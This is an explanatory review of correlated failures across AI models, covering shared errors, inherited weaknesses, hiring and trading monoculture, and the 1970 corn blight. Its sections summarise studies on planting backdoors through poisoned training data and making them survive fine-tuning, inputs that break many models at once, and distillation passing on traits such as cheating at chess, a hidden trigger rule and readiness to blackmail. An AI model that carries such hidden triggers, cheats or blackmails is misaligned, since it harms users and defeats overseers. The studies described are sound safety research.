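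Models sometimes make the same mistake even on questions that have been checked for flaws. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a problem about effective gravity that had passed a screen for ambiguous or defective questions. Sixteen model configurations attempted it three times each, and 27 of the 48 attempts gave the same wrong number. The problem was not multiple-choice, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

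### What remains after adjusting for difficulty

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes the most thorough case that models may fail together because some questions are harder than others. Raghavan co-wrote the paper that formalized algorithmic monoculture, and Garg co-wrote the 350-model study. Their paper reanalyses the leaderboard data using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts from these how likely the model is to answer correctly. The residual correlation, which is what remains after accounting for these predictions, was far smaller than earlier estimates for most pairs of models and slightly negative for some.

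Jo and colleagues show why this result does not establish that the models were close to independent. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If it were applied to 100 copies of one model, all of them would pass or fail each question together, so the method would classify every question as very easy or very hard and find no correlation left to explain. Something similar happened with real data. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the residual correlations looked like noise, but after they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models looked similar to one another.

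Jo and colleagues fitted a separate difficulty for each answer option, so a wrong option that attracts every model counts as part of the question's difficulty. If the models all picked up the same misconception from the same web pages, this method would count their shared mistakes as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough description of the questions can account for any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide, before looking at the data, which kinds of agreement to attribute to difficulty.

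Zinner's *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026), published by the research site Future Shock, applied a similar adjustment for difficulty to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, and the median residual correlation after the adjustment was −0.018. The two are on different scales, so their difference isn't the share due to difficulty. The problem of the 100 copies also applies, because fitting difficulty to the same models' answers pulls the average residual towards zero. Only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to be compared.

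Zinner then gave 1,500 new questions to ten models. This time a small positive residual remained between models of different families (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093). If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, ten such models would spread the remaining risk about as well as six independent ones. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) also found little left over in 24 models. The largest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model.

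How a deployer should interpret a high CAPA and a low residual depends on what they want to know. Suppose every model misreads the same unusual clause in a lease. Every tenant with that clause gets bad advice, whichever company's model they ask and whether the cause was a hard clause or a common flaw in training. The unadjusted rate of joint failure matters most for these tenants, because adjusting for difficulty removes the cases that hurt them. The residual is more useful to a law firm deciding whether to buy a second model, since the second model will also misread a clause that is hard for every model. However, "hard" here means hard for the models in the study. A human lawyer might find the clause easy, in which case sending it to a person would help where another model would not.

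Benchmarks also provide little evidence about what happens when several models receive the same bad input. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) asked eight model services to find and repair errors planted in 1,677 items. The average failure rate was 59.2% when each service received a separately drawn version of the error and 59.9% when all eight received the same version. But the number of items that all eight failed to repair rose from 77 to 117 when they shared a version. This pattern is consistent with correlated failure, which can make joint failures more common without changing the average failure rate. The result is suggestive at best, because the study did not meet its own criteria for a confirmed result.

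### Which models fail together?

A deployer that wants a backup needs to know which models are least alike, and company names seem to be a poor guide. When Zinner grouped models by their pattern of failures, the groups matched developers about as well as random groups would. On a scale where 0 is a random match and 1 a perfect one, the score was 0.012 for the older data and −0.071 for the new panel. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found two clusters on the Hugging Face leaderboard that seemed to follow the models' origins. The open models on it often descend from one another, so origin may be more informative there than among commercial products.

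Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict joint failure from the patterns in models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, about 190,000 texts, and measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more room than compressing one alone. With C for compressed size, the distance between texts x and y is

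(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two joined together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6.

Two texts can also look different because one uses more punctuation or a different alphabet. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps the mix of characters but destroys their order. They measured the distances between the shuffled texts, then subtracted the part of the original distances that was predictable from these new ones. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, an estimate of how differently two models produce text, based only on their outputs.

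They then tested the same 38 models on ten unrelated benchmarks, asking each question five times. They measured joint failure by how often two models gave the same wrong answer, compared with the rate expected from the other 36 models' answers. This baseline is better than assuming that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Unlike CAPA, the measure doesn't count agreement on correct answers.

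Pairs of models with more diverse writing shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four when each was analyzed alone. Similarity of meaning had almost no correlation with shared errors (−0.019) after controlling for accuracy. The most diverse pairs had about half as much excess joint failure as the least diverse.

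Patterns in the models' writing predicted joint failure better than similarity in content did. Whether they also predict it better than provider labels is unclear, because the main analysis did not include providers. The correlation of −0.216 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in rank. Its sign also depends on the shuffling step, since greater raw compression distance went with slightly more joint failure rather than less. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a team of models chosen this way makes fewer mistakes. For now, a deployer would learn more by running two candidate models on a few hundred of its own cases and counting the errors they share.

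### Why separately trained models converge

Different AI models can make the same mistakes, and the most popular explanation is that all the companies train their models on much the same web text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put the same questions about 300 writing systems to four families of models and collected 12,000 answers. All four families departed from the expected answers in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to the shared web text because the families otherwise differ in design and training. The inference is reasonable, but the study did not include a model trained on different text for comparison.

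*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared beliefs than they appear, because a forecast's error is the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any belief about the world. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but its data cannot separate their effects.

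Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Companies may be rewarding the same style of answer during this further training, or they may be using similar example data.

Architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. Almost all well-known language models use a design called the transformer. Goel and colleagues looked at models that use an alternative, Mamba, and tentatively concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. The 8-point effect of a common architecture on the Hugging Face leaderboard seems to conflict with this, but open models with the same architecture often start from the same base model, which may explain the effect. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's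 outputs, can also pass errors between models with different names.

Models may also converge because they are all becoming more accurate. As they stop missing easy questions, their remaining errors collect on the same hard or faulty ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Their finding does not rule out wrong answer keys as a cause, since these can also occur on easy questions.

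All of these studies compare finished models, whose makers chose the data, tuning and architecture together. Researchers could run a cleaner test by training several small models from scratch, changing only one of these factors at a time, and counting the errors the models share on questions with verified answers.

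## Do models inherit the weaknesses of the model they were built from?

Most developers who want a specialised model adapt an existing one instead of training one from scratch, and the new model can inherit the original's weaknesses along with its abilities. The most direct method is fine-tuning, in which the developer copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and adjusts them by training on new examples. Alternatively, the developer can train a different model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation. Models with no such link can still acquire the same fault if their training data contain the same contaminated documents. Inherited weaknesses have also been a problem in plant breeding, where hybrids bred from Texas-cytoplasm maize were susceptible to the same disease.

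### Copied weights

Foundation-Sec is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for cybersecurity work. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared how the two models decide whether to block commands written in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Fine-tuning had strengthened a pathway that already existed in Llama, rather than building a new detector, and had concentrated the decision in fewer components. An input that misleads this pathway in Llama might therefore also mislead it in Foundation-Sec, although the paper attributes some new weaknesses to fine-tuning itself.

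Inputs that break a base model don't always break models built from it. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) studied models that interpret both images and text, and found that images which defeat the base model's safeguards often fail against a fully fine-tuned version. But it also showed that someone with access only to the public base model can find inputs that work on private models fine-tuned from it. So if known attacks fail on a fine-tuned model, its deployer learns little about whether the underlying weakness remains.

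Fine-tuning can also introduce weaknesses that the base model did not have. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well safeguards withstand changes to a model, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on even harmless examples destabilised the safeguards. If two companies fine-tune the same model and both products become easier to misuse, the cause may be the fine-tuning rather than the base model.

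### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can pass on an unwanted trait even when the developer deletes the answers that show it. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

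They also found that the effect largely required teacher and student to share a base model. For example, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues tested this requirement with a million number sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, but before training it had not done so once in 1,000 answers. A shared base therefore makes the effect much stronger, but a weak effect can occur without one.

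Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. The shift changes what the teacher writes about animals and slightly changes which digits it picks. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those digits, training nudges its activity in the same direction, so it picks up the love of cats too. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so training on the same digits doesn't pass on the love of cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared.

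Researchers dispute how robust subliminal learning is. Most of the experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also tended to fade when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing.

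Feng and colleagues at first saw much the same thing. After training on about 26,000 number sequences, a student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained and 87% of the time when only the smallest LoRA add-on was. But with 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, needed only 10,000 sequences because they shifted the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving it an instruction. "Artifact" is therefore too strong a word, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect depends heavily on training choices. If a developer trained two models on the same data with different settings, only one of them could end up with the trait.

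*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with traits that matter more than a fondness for cats. In one, students were trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards cheating in a computer chess game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. In another, the teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with a man's name. The teacher and student shared a base model in these experiments, so subliminal learning matters most when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base.

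When the teacher and student have different base models, the content of the teacher's ordinary answers seems to be a bigger problem. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 everyday prompts. The Qwen model often denied documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen. A filter found only four prompts or answers that touched on such subjects, and Conmy removed them. The Llama student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training and 44% for its teacher.

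Conmy does not know what passed the trait on, but mentions early follow-up work that points to more general political content. Deleting suspicious examples didn't solve the problem, but the rate fell to about 5% after Conmy added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model. Whether a trait is passed on could also depend on the student, since another teacher's readiness to commit blackmail in a test scenario passed to one student but not to another.

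### How many inputs does it take to break a group?

These experiments follow a trait from one teacher to one student. The risk of correlated failure depends on whether many students of the same teacher become vulnerable to the same inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a measure of this. For a given request, the systemic adversarial robustness (SAR) of a group is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break a chosen share of its models, divided by the size of the group:

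SAR = k/M

Here M is the number of models, and k is the smallest number of inputs needed to break the chosen share of them. A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs makes it respond unsafely. If no set of inputs can break that share, SAR is defined as 1. A low SAR means that a few inputs can break many models.

Suppose there are two groups of four models, A to D, and only four possible inputs. The table lists the models that each input breaks.

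| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | A, B, C and D | A |
| Input 2 | None | B |
| Input 3 | None | C |
| Input 4 | None | D |
| SAR for half the group | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SAR for the whole group | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Every model in both groups resists three of the four inputs, so testing the models one at a time would show no difference between the groups. But one input breaks every model in Group 1, while it takes all four to break every model in Group 2.

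Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured SAR in groups of open language models before and after distillation, using requests that a safe model should refuse. They trained every model in a group first on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then on answers attributed to Claude Opus. The next table gives the mean number of inputs needed to break the whole group.

| | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
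|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The number fell at every step. The teacher that accounted for most of the fall was DeepSeek-R1 in the larger group and Claude Opus in the smaller one. The larger group was still far from a complete monoculture, in which one input would break all eight models.

### Is the shared teacher to blame?

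A fall in SAR doesn't prove that the models now share more weaknesses. Suppose one input breaks models A, B and C, and nothing breaks D. SAR for the whole group is then 1. If fine-tuning makes D, and only D, vulnerable to a second input, the two inputs together can break the whole group and SAR falls to 0.5. The group has become easier to break, even though the models share no more weaknesses than before.

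In a separate group of ten small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SAR for 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. SAR also began to fall earlier in training. The larger drop in SAR is consistent with growing overlap between the models' weaknesses, but individual weakening could account for some, perhaps much, of it.

An experiment with simpler models better separates overlap from individual weakness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied models to recognise handwritten digits, then trained them further on labels from a single teacher. Afterwards, far fewer inputs were needed to break 85% of the group, although each model was about as easy to break individually as before. So a common teacher can increase overlap without making individual models weaker. It is less certain that this happened to the language models. A good check would be to give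 each language model a different teacher and see whether SAR falls by as much.

The counts are also upper bounds, because a better search might break the same group with fewer inputs. For a group of eight, even a search that found the most damaging input at each step could use about three times the true minimum. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same downward trend with other search methods, so it is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

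The choice of models is a more serious limit. The groups are small, and none includes the commercial GPT, Claude or Gemini models that most deployers use. The models in the six-model group also started as base models without safety training, so they are a poor guide to how distillation affects working safeguards. The results are good evidence that distillation can make a group of models easier to break, but they don't show how much it has done so among widely used models.

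### Do planted faults survive further training?

Researchers can study inheritance more precisely by planting a fault in a model themselves. The fault, usually called a backdoor, makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check whether the fault is still there at every stage of training.

Very little contaminated data may be enough to plant a backdoor, a fault set off by a trigger in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). About 250 contaminated documents made all of them produce gibberish in response to the trigger, while 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,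 but this did not weaken the fault. Companies that collect text from the same web pages could therefore end up with the same fault in their models, even if their datasets differ greatly in size.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar fault, but they did not test whether faults survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They contaminated 0.1% of the initial training text, then put the models through three stages of clean training to make them into agents. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, one type of trigger had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Another type had a much lower rate, at 13.1% and then 10.5%. A trigger counted as successful if the fault appeared at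 least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt was lower.

That 0.1% is about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The fault still appeared occasionally when Hu and colleagues reduced the contamination to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the earlier study. It was also more persistent in larger models, but the largest one tested is tiny by commercial standards, so it is unclear whether this trend continues.

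Faults in copied weights can last through fine-tuning too, especially if someone designs them to. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took a coding model with a backdoor (a deliberately planted fault) and fine-tuned it on clean examples. Afterward, an ordinary backdoor worked 20% of the time, while one designed to withstand fine-tuning worked 74% of the time. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that ordinary backdoors fade over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, while those built to last persist at a rate of over 99%.

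The lower figures are probably the better guide for accidental faults, because nobody designed them to last. A deployer still can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove inherited faults, and ordinary performance tests may not reveal them. Hu and colleagues' contaminated models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

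## When does everyone lose by choosing the same best model?

Sharing a model can do harm even if the model works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that two employers can each have good reason to adopt the same accurate hiring algorithm and both hire worse people as a result.

### Two firms and one algorithm

In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement, which is independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

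Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $20,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every ranking is either entirely right or exactly backwards. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, and each firm's own judgement is right 70% of the time.

| Rankings used | Chance that a firm hires the best candidate | Average value of a hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 91% | $51,300 each |
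| One uses the algorithm | 94% | $58,200 with it, $48,200 without |
| Both use the algorithm | 80% | $50,000 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival relies on its own judgement, switching to the algorithm raises the average value of a firm's hire from $51,300 to $58,200. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from $48,200 to $50,000. So both adopt it, and each ends up $1,300 worse off than if neither had. When they share the algorithm, both miss the best candidate every time the algorithm is wrong, which is 20% of the time, compared with 9% when they judge separately and both have to be wrong to miss her.

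The total is highest, at $106,400, when only one firm uses the algorithm. That arrangement doesn't last, because the other firm gains by switching too.

The trap exists only if the algorithm is moderately more accurate than the firms' own judgement. In this example, its accuracy has to be between about 78% and 83%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better by using its own judgement. Above it, two firms sharing the algorithm hire better people than two firms using their own judgement.

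Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range exists, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, if two conditions hold. First, the firm hiring second must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Second, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate at the top of either list must still be worth more, on average, than the candidate in second place on the same list.

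In the example, when two such rankings disagree, the top candidate on either list is equally likely to be the best or the worst, and so is worth $50,000 on average. The second candidate is worth only $20,000, so the condition holds. If the second candidate were worth $80,000, the condition would fail. Two firms whose judgement was right 70% of the time would then hire candidates worth a total of $150,000 on average by sharing one ranking, but only $137,400 by using two.

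Whether the conditions hold in general depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. They always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, in which the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, and φ, which is greater than 1, measures accuracy. When φ is 2, each extra misordered pair makes a ranking half as likely. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that the conditions hold for three candidates whose scores contain normally distributed errors. But in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

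The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one example, three firms choose among four candidates with values between 0 and 1, and the average hire is worth about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%.

Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on this loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. For any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, the best possible set of choices yields at most twice the value that firms obtain by each choosing for itself.

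The proof compares the candidates each firm would hire under the best arrangement with those it hires when firms choose selfishly. In the selfish outcome, some of the people a firm would have hired under the best arrangement have gone to firms ahead of it. If these people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the selfish outcome is worth at least that half, because it includes them. Otherwise, at least half of the total comes from people who are still available when each firm chooses. Each firm could get its share of that value by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms' existing hires must together be worth at least as much.

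The bound holds only if no hire has negative value and each ranking is more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly. Because it is a worst-case bound, it allows much larger losses than those in the examples above, up to half of the total available value.

### The same people failing everywhere

An applicant has a different worry from an employer's, which is that one algorithm's mistake could become a rejection everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenization for this. It means that the same people or cases receive the same bad result from many separate decision-makers. Their measure is

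H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / share expected if failures were independent

If three employers each reject half of the same applicants, and decide independently, 12.5% of applicants would be expected to be rejected by all three. If 25% are rejected by all three, H is 2, because that is twice the expected rate.

They tested whether shared components raise H by training sets of models to predict different facts about the same people, such as employment and health insurance status. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

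Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. On a set of celebrity photographs, Bommasani and colleagues found that models built on a common foundation failed together less than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what they expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all learned the same quirks because they had seen only those photographs, while the foundation model had learned from a much wider range of images.

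Failures also overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they fine-tuned the whole model, for both images and text. Fine-tuning may make products built on one model less alike, though it doesn't reliably remove inherited faults. Different prompts may help too. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models and found that they were similar, but that varying the prompts produced some diversity.

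These were laboratory models, and some of their tasks, such as spotting earrings, were trivial. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On all 11 datasets, the three competing systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%, so with independent errors all three would have failed together 2.7% of the time. The actual rate was 12.9%, so H was nearly 5.

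Improving one system did little for the people whom all three failed. When a system improved, both rivals had also been wrong on 27% of its earlier errors, but on only 10% of the errors it fixed. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on a set of customer opinions, and none of them was a case that both rivals had also got wrong.

Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficult cases, because a case can be hard for machines and easy for people. They easily labelled a sample of facial expressions that every system got wrong. But people also fail on the same cases as each other. On photographs of skin conditions, dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'.

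The largest study since then, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and only 42 served more than one employer. But applicants played largely the same games for every position, and pymetrics reused their results for 330 days.

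Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. Among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so independent decisions would have produced rates of roughly 3% and 0.02%. (This is approximate, since rejection rates varied by position.)

The pattern could also arise without a shared vendor, because employers who judge independently will still tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues address this by reanalysing an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections clustered no more than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make independent employers agree. The comparison therefore doesn't establish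 how much of the pattern came from using pymetrics.

A simulation in the same study ran 939 of the applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Each applicant received recommendations from at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the chance of receiving no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

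These studies count rejections, but an economist might object that employers still have to fill their vacancies. If 1,000 people want 500 jobs, 500 people will go without, whatever algorithm the employers use. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) builds this constraint into a model with many firms and applicants who have preferences about where they work.

In the model, a shared evaluator helps the average successful applicant. An applicant who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them, so she gets an offer from each and takes her favourite. With independent evaluators, a good applicant may score well only at a firm she ranked low.

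Firms do better with independent evaluators. An applicant then gets a job if at least one firm scores her above the cutoff, so her highest score decides the outcome. As the number of firms grows, the highest score becomes a reliable guide to ability, and almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. This only works if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common enough, the highest score mostly reflects luck, and the advantage disappears.

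Independent evaluators also help people more if they have the means to submit many applications. Each extra application is another chance to get a high score, whereas a shared evaluator would give the same score again.

In October 2026, the Russian technology site SecurityLab reported on a simulation that addresses this question, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). The article is titled *Один ИИ для всех работодателей оказался не так опасен, как считалось* ("One AI for all employers turned out to be less dangerous than thought") (Antipov, 2026). Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model.

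A simulation of 1,000 candidates compared three hiring systems. In the first, all firms shared a single noisy estimate of each candidate's value. In the second, each firm had its own independent estimate. In the third, called an ensemble, all firms used the average of those independent estimates. The ensemble led to the best hires, followed closely by the independent estimates, and the single shared estimate led to the worst. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

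The ensemble is more accurate because averaging cancels errors. Each estimate's error had a standard deviation of 0.5, which fell to 0.1 when 25 estimates were averaged. But this depends on the errors being independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation would fall only to about 0.36, because the shared part of the error does not average out. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that independence is implausible and that pooling may be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's separate assessments.

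They are unconvinced by the worry about exclusion because a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job, but not how many people are. Independent algorithms can also exclude good candidates. If each firm has only one vacancy and a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second may get no job.

They are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may stop learning. If a good candidate has an unlucky start, every firm sees the same poor record and none gives her another chance. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that began with separate information made better hires than firms that began with the same information. Pooling the separate information again produced the best hires.

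The pymetrics study is compatible with this work because it counts people whom the algorithm did not recommend, while the simulations count people without jobs. Hedden and Raghavan argue that being considered by a recruiter is worth little unless it leads to a job, which seems right for a single vacancy. But their doubts about lasting exclusion depend partly on algorithms responding to changes in a candidate's record, and pymetrics kept using the same game results for most of a year.

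The argument also depends on the number of good outcomes being fixed. Three speech-recognition systems can all fail to understand someone's accent, and no other customer gains as a result. The same is true of a missed diagnosis or bad legal advice. So for most uses of a foundation model, shared errors can increase the number of people harmed as well as change who they are.

### The same bad information

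In a financial market, each trader's decisions change the prices that everyone else faces. Ross and colleagues studied markets in which many of the traders are language models. They tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios, which gave a lower bound on what diversification could achieve and also showed which models behaved alike. For each model, they averaged its five decisions per scenario and took the part that mispricing did not explain, then compared the results for each of the 21 pairs.

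Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. A regression on each pair's average capability and whether the two models came from the same company explained 47% to 58% of the variation in correlation, depending on the measure of capability. Sharing a company had no statistically significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

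The data are too limited to support such a firm conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and the result is less certain than its p-values imply. The appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven would include only three same-company pairs, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Most of the models were also small, low-cost versions. The link with capability is more believable because larger comparisons of models' errors also found it.

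Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after another third. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. Each market contained only one language model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

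When the information was sound, replacing noise traders with AI traders kept the price closer to the true value for all three models. The models' decisions were correlated but correct, so the correlation did no harm. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error ranged from about 1.3 with Gemini to 2.1 with Sonnet. Gemini had the lowest error because it traded most aggressively when it detected a gap between the price and the true value. These results come from five random seeds per condition.

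In another experiment, with only three seeds per condition, every AI trader received the same eight false comments in every round. Each comment said that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, a trader that reduced it by 25% would get 90, and so would sell at a price of 100 when it should have bought.

With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times as high as with noise traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Haiku 54% and Gemini 68%. With neutral commentary, all three had always done so. Noise traders were a safe baseline here partly because they read nothing, so nobody could mislead them.

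The experiment is good evidence that shared misinformation can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of sharing a model, because Ross and colleagues never mixed models in one market or gave traders different commentary. Their mathematics implies that mixing models would remove errors specific to one model family but not those caused by information every trader receives. The misinformation misled some models more than others, so a mix might have done better than Sonnet alone, but even Gemini traded the wrong way about a third of the time.

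## What happened when crops became genetically uniform?

Farmers planted genetically uniform crops long before anyone shared an AI model, so agriculture has a much longer record of the failures uniformity can cause. The best-documented is the southern corn leaf blight epidemic that crossed the United States in 1970. The corn (maize) looked diverse because seed companies sold many hybrids, but most contained the same small piece of genetic material, which the companies had bred in to save labour.

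### How one trait spread through different hybrids

A corn plant is both male and female. The tassel at the top sheds pollen, and the silks on the ears receive it. To make hybrid seed, a company grows two inbred lines side by side and has to stop one of them from pollinating itself. For decades, workers did this by walking through the fields and pulling the tassels off that line, a job called detasseling.

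Texas male-sterile cytoplasm made removing tassels unnecessary. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it includes the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy and carry a few genes of their own. Plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen, so a company could use them as the female parent and leave their tassels on. A gene from the male parent could restore fertility, so the farmer's crop would still produce pollen and set grain.

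Corn inherits its cytoplasm only from the mother, so breeders could put the Texas type into almost any line. They fertilised a Texas plant with pollen from the line they wanted, then kept fertilising each generation of offspring with pollen from that same line. Each cross halves the original plant's share of the genes in the nucleus, so only about 1.6% remains after six crosses, but the offspring still inherit all their cytoplasm from the Texas line. The result was a line that was almost the same as the old one but made no pollen.

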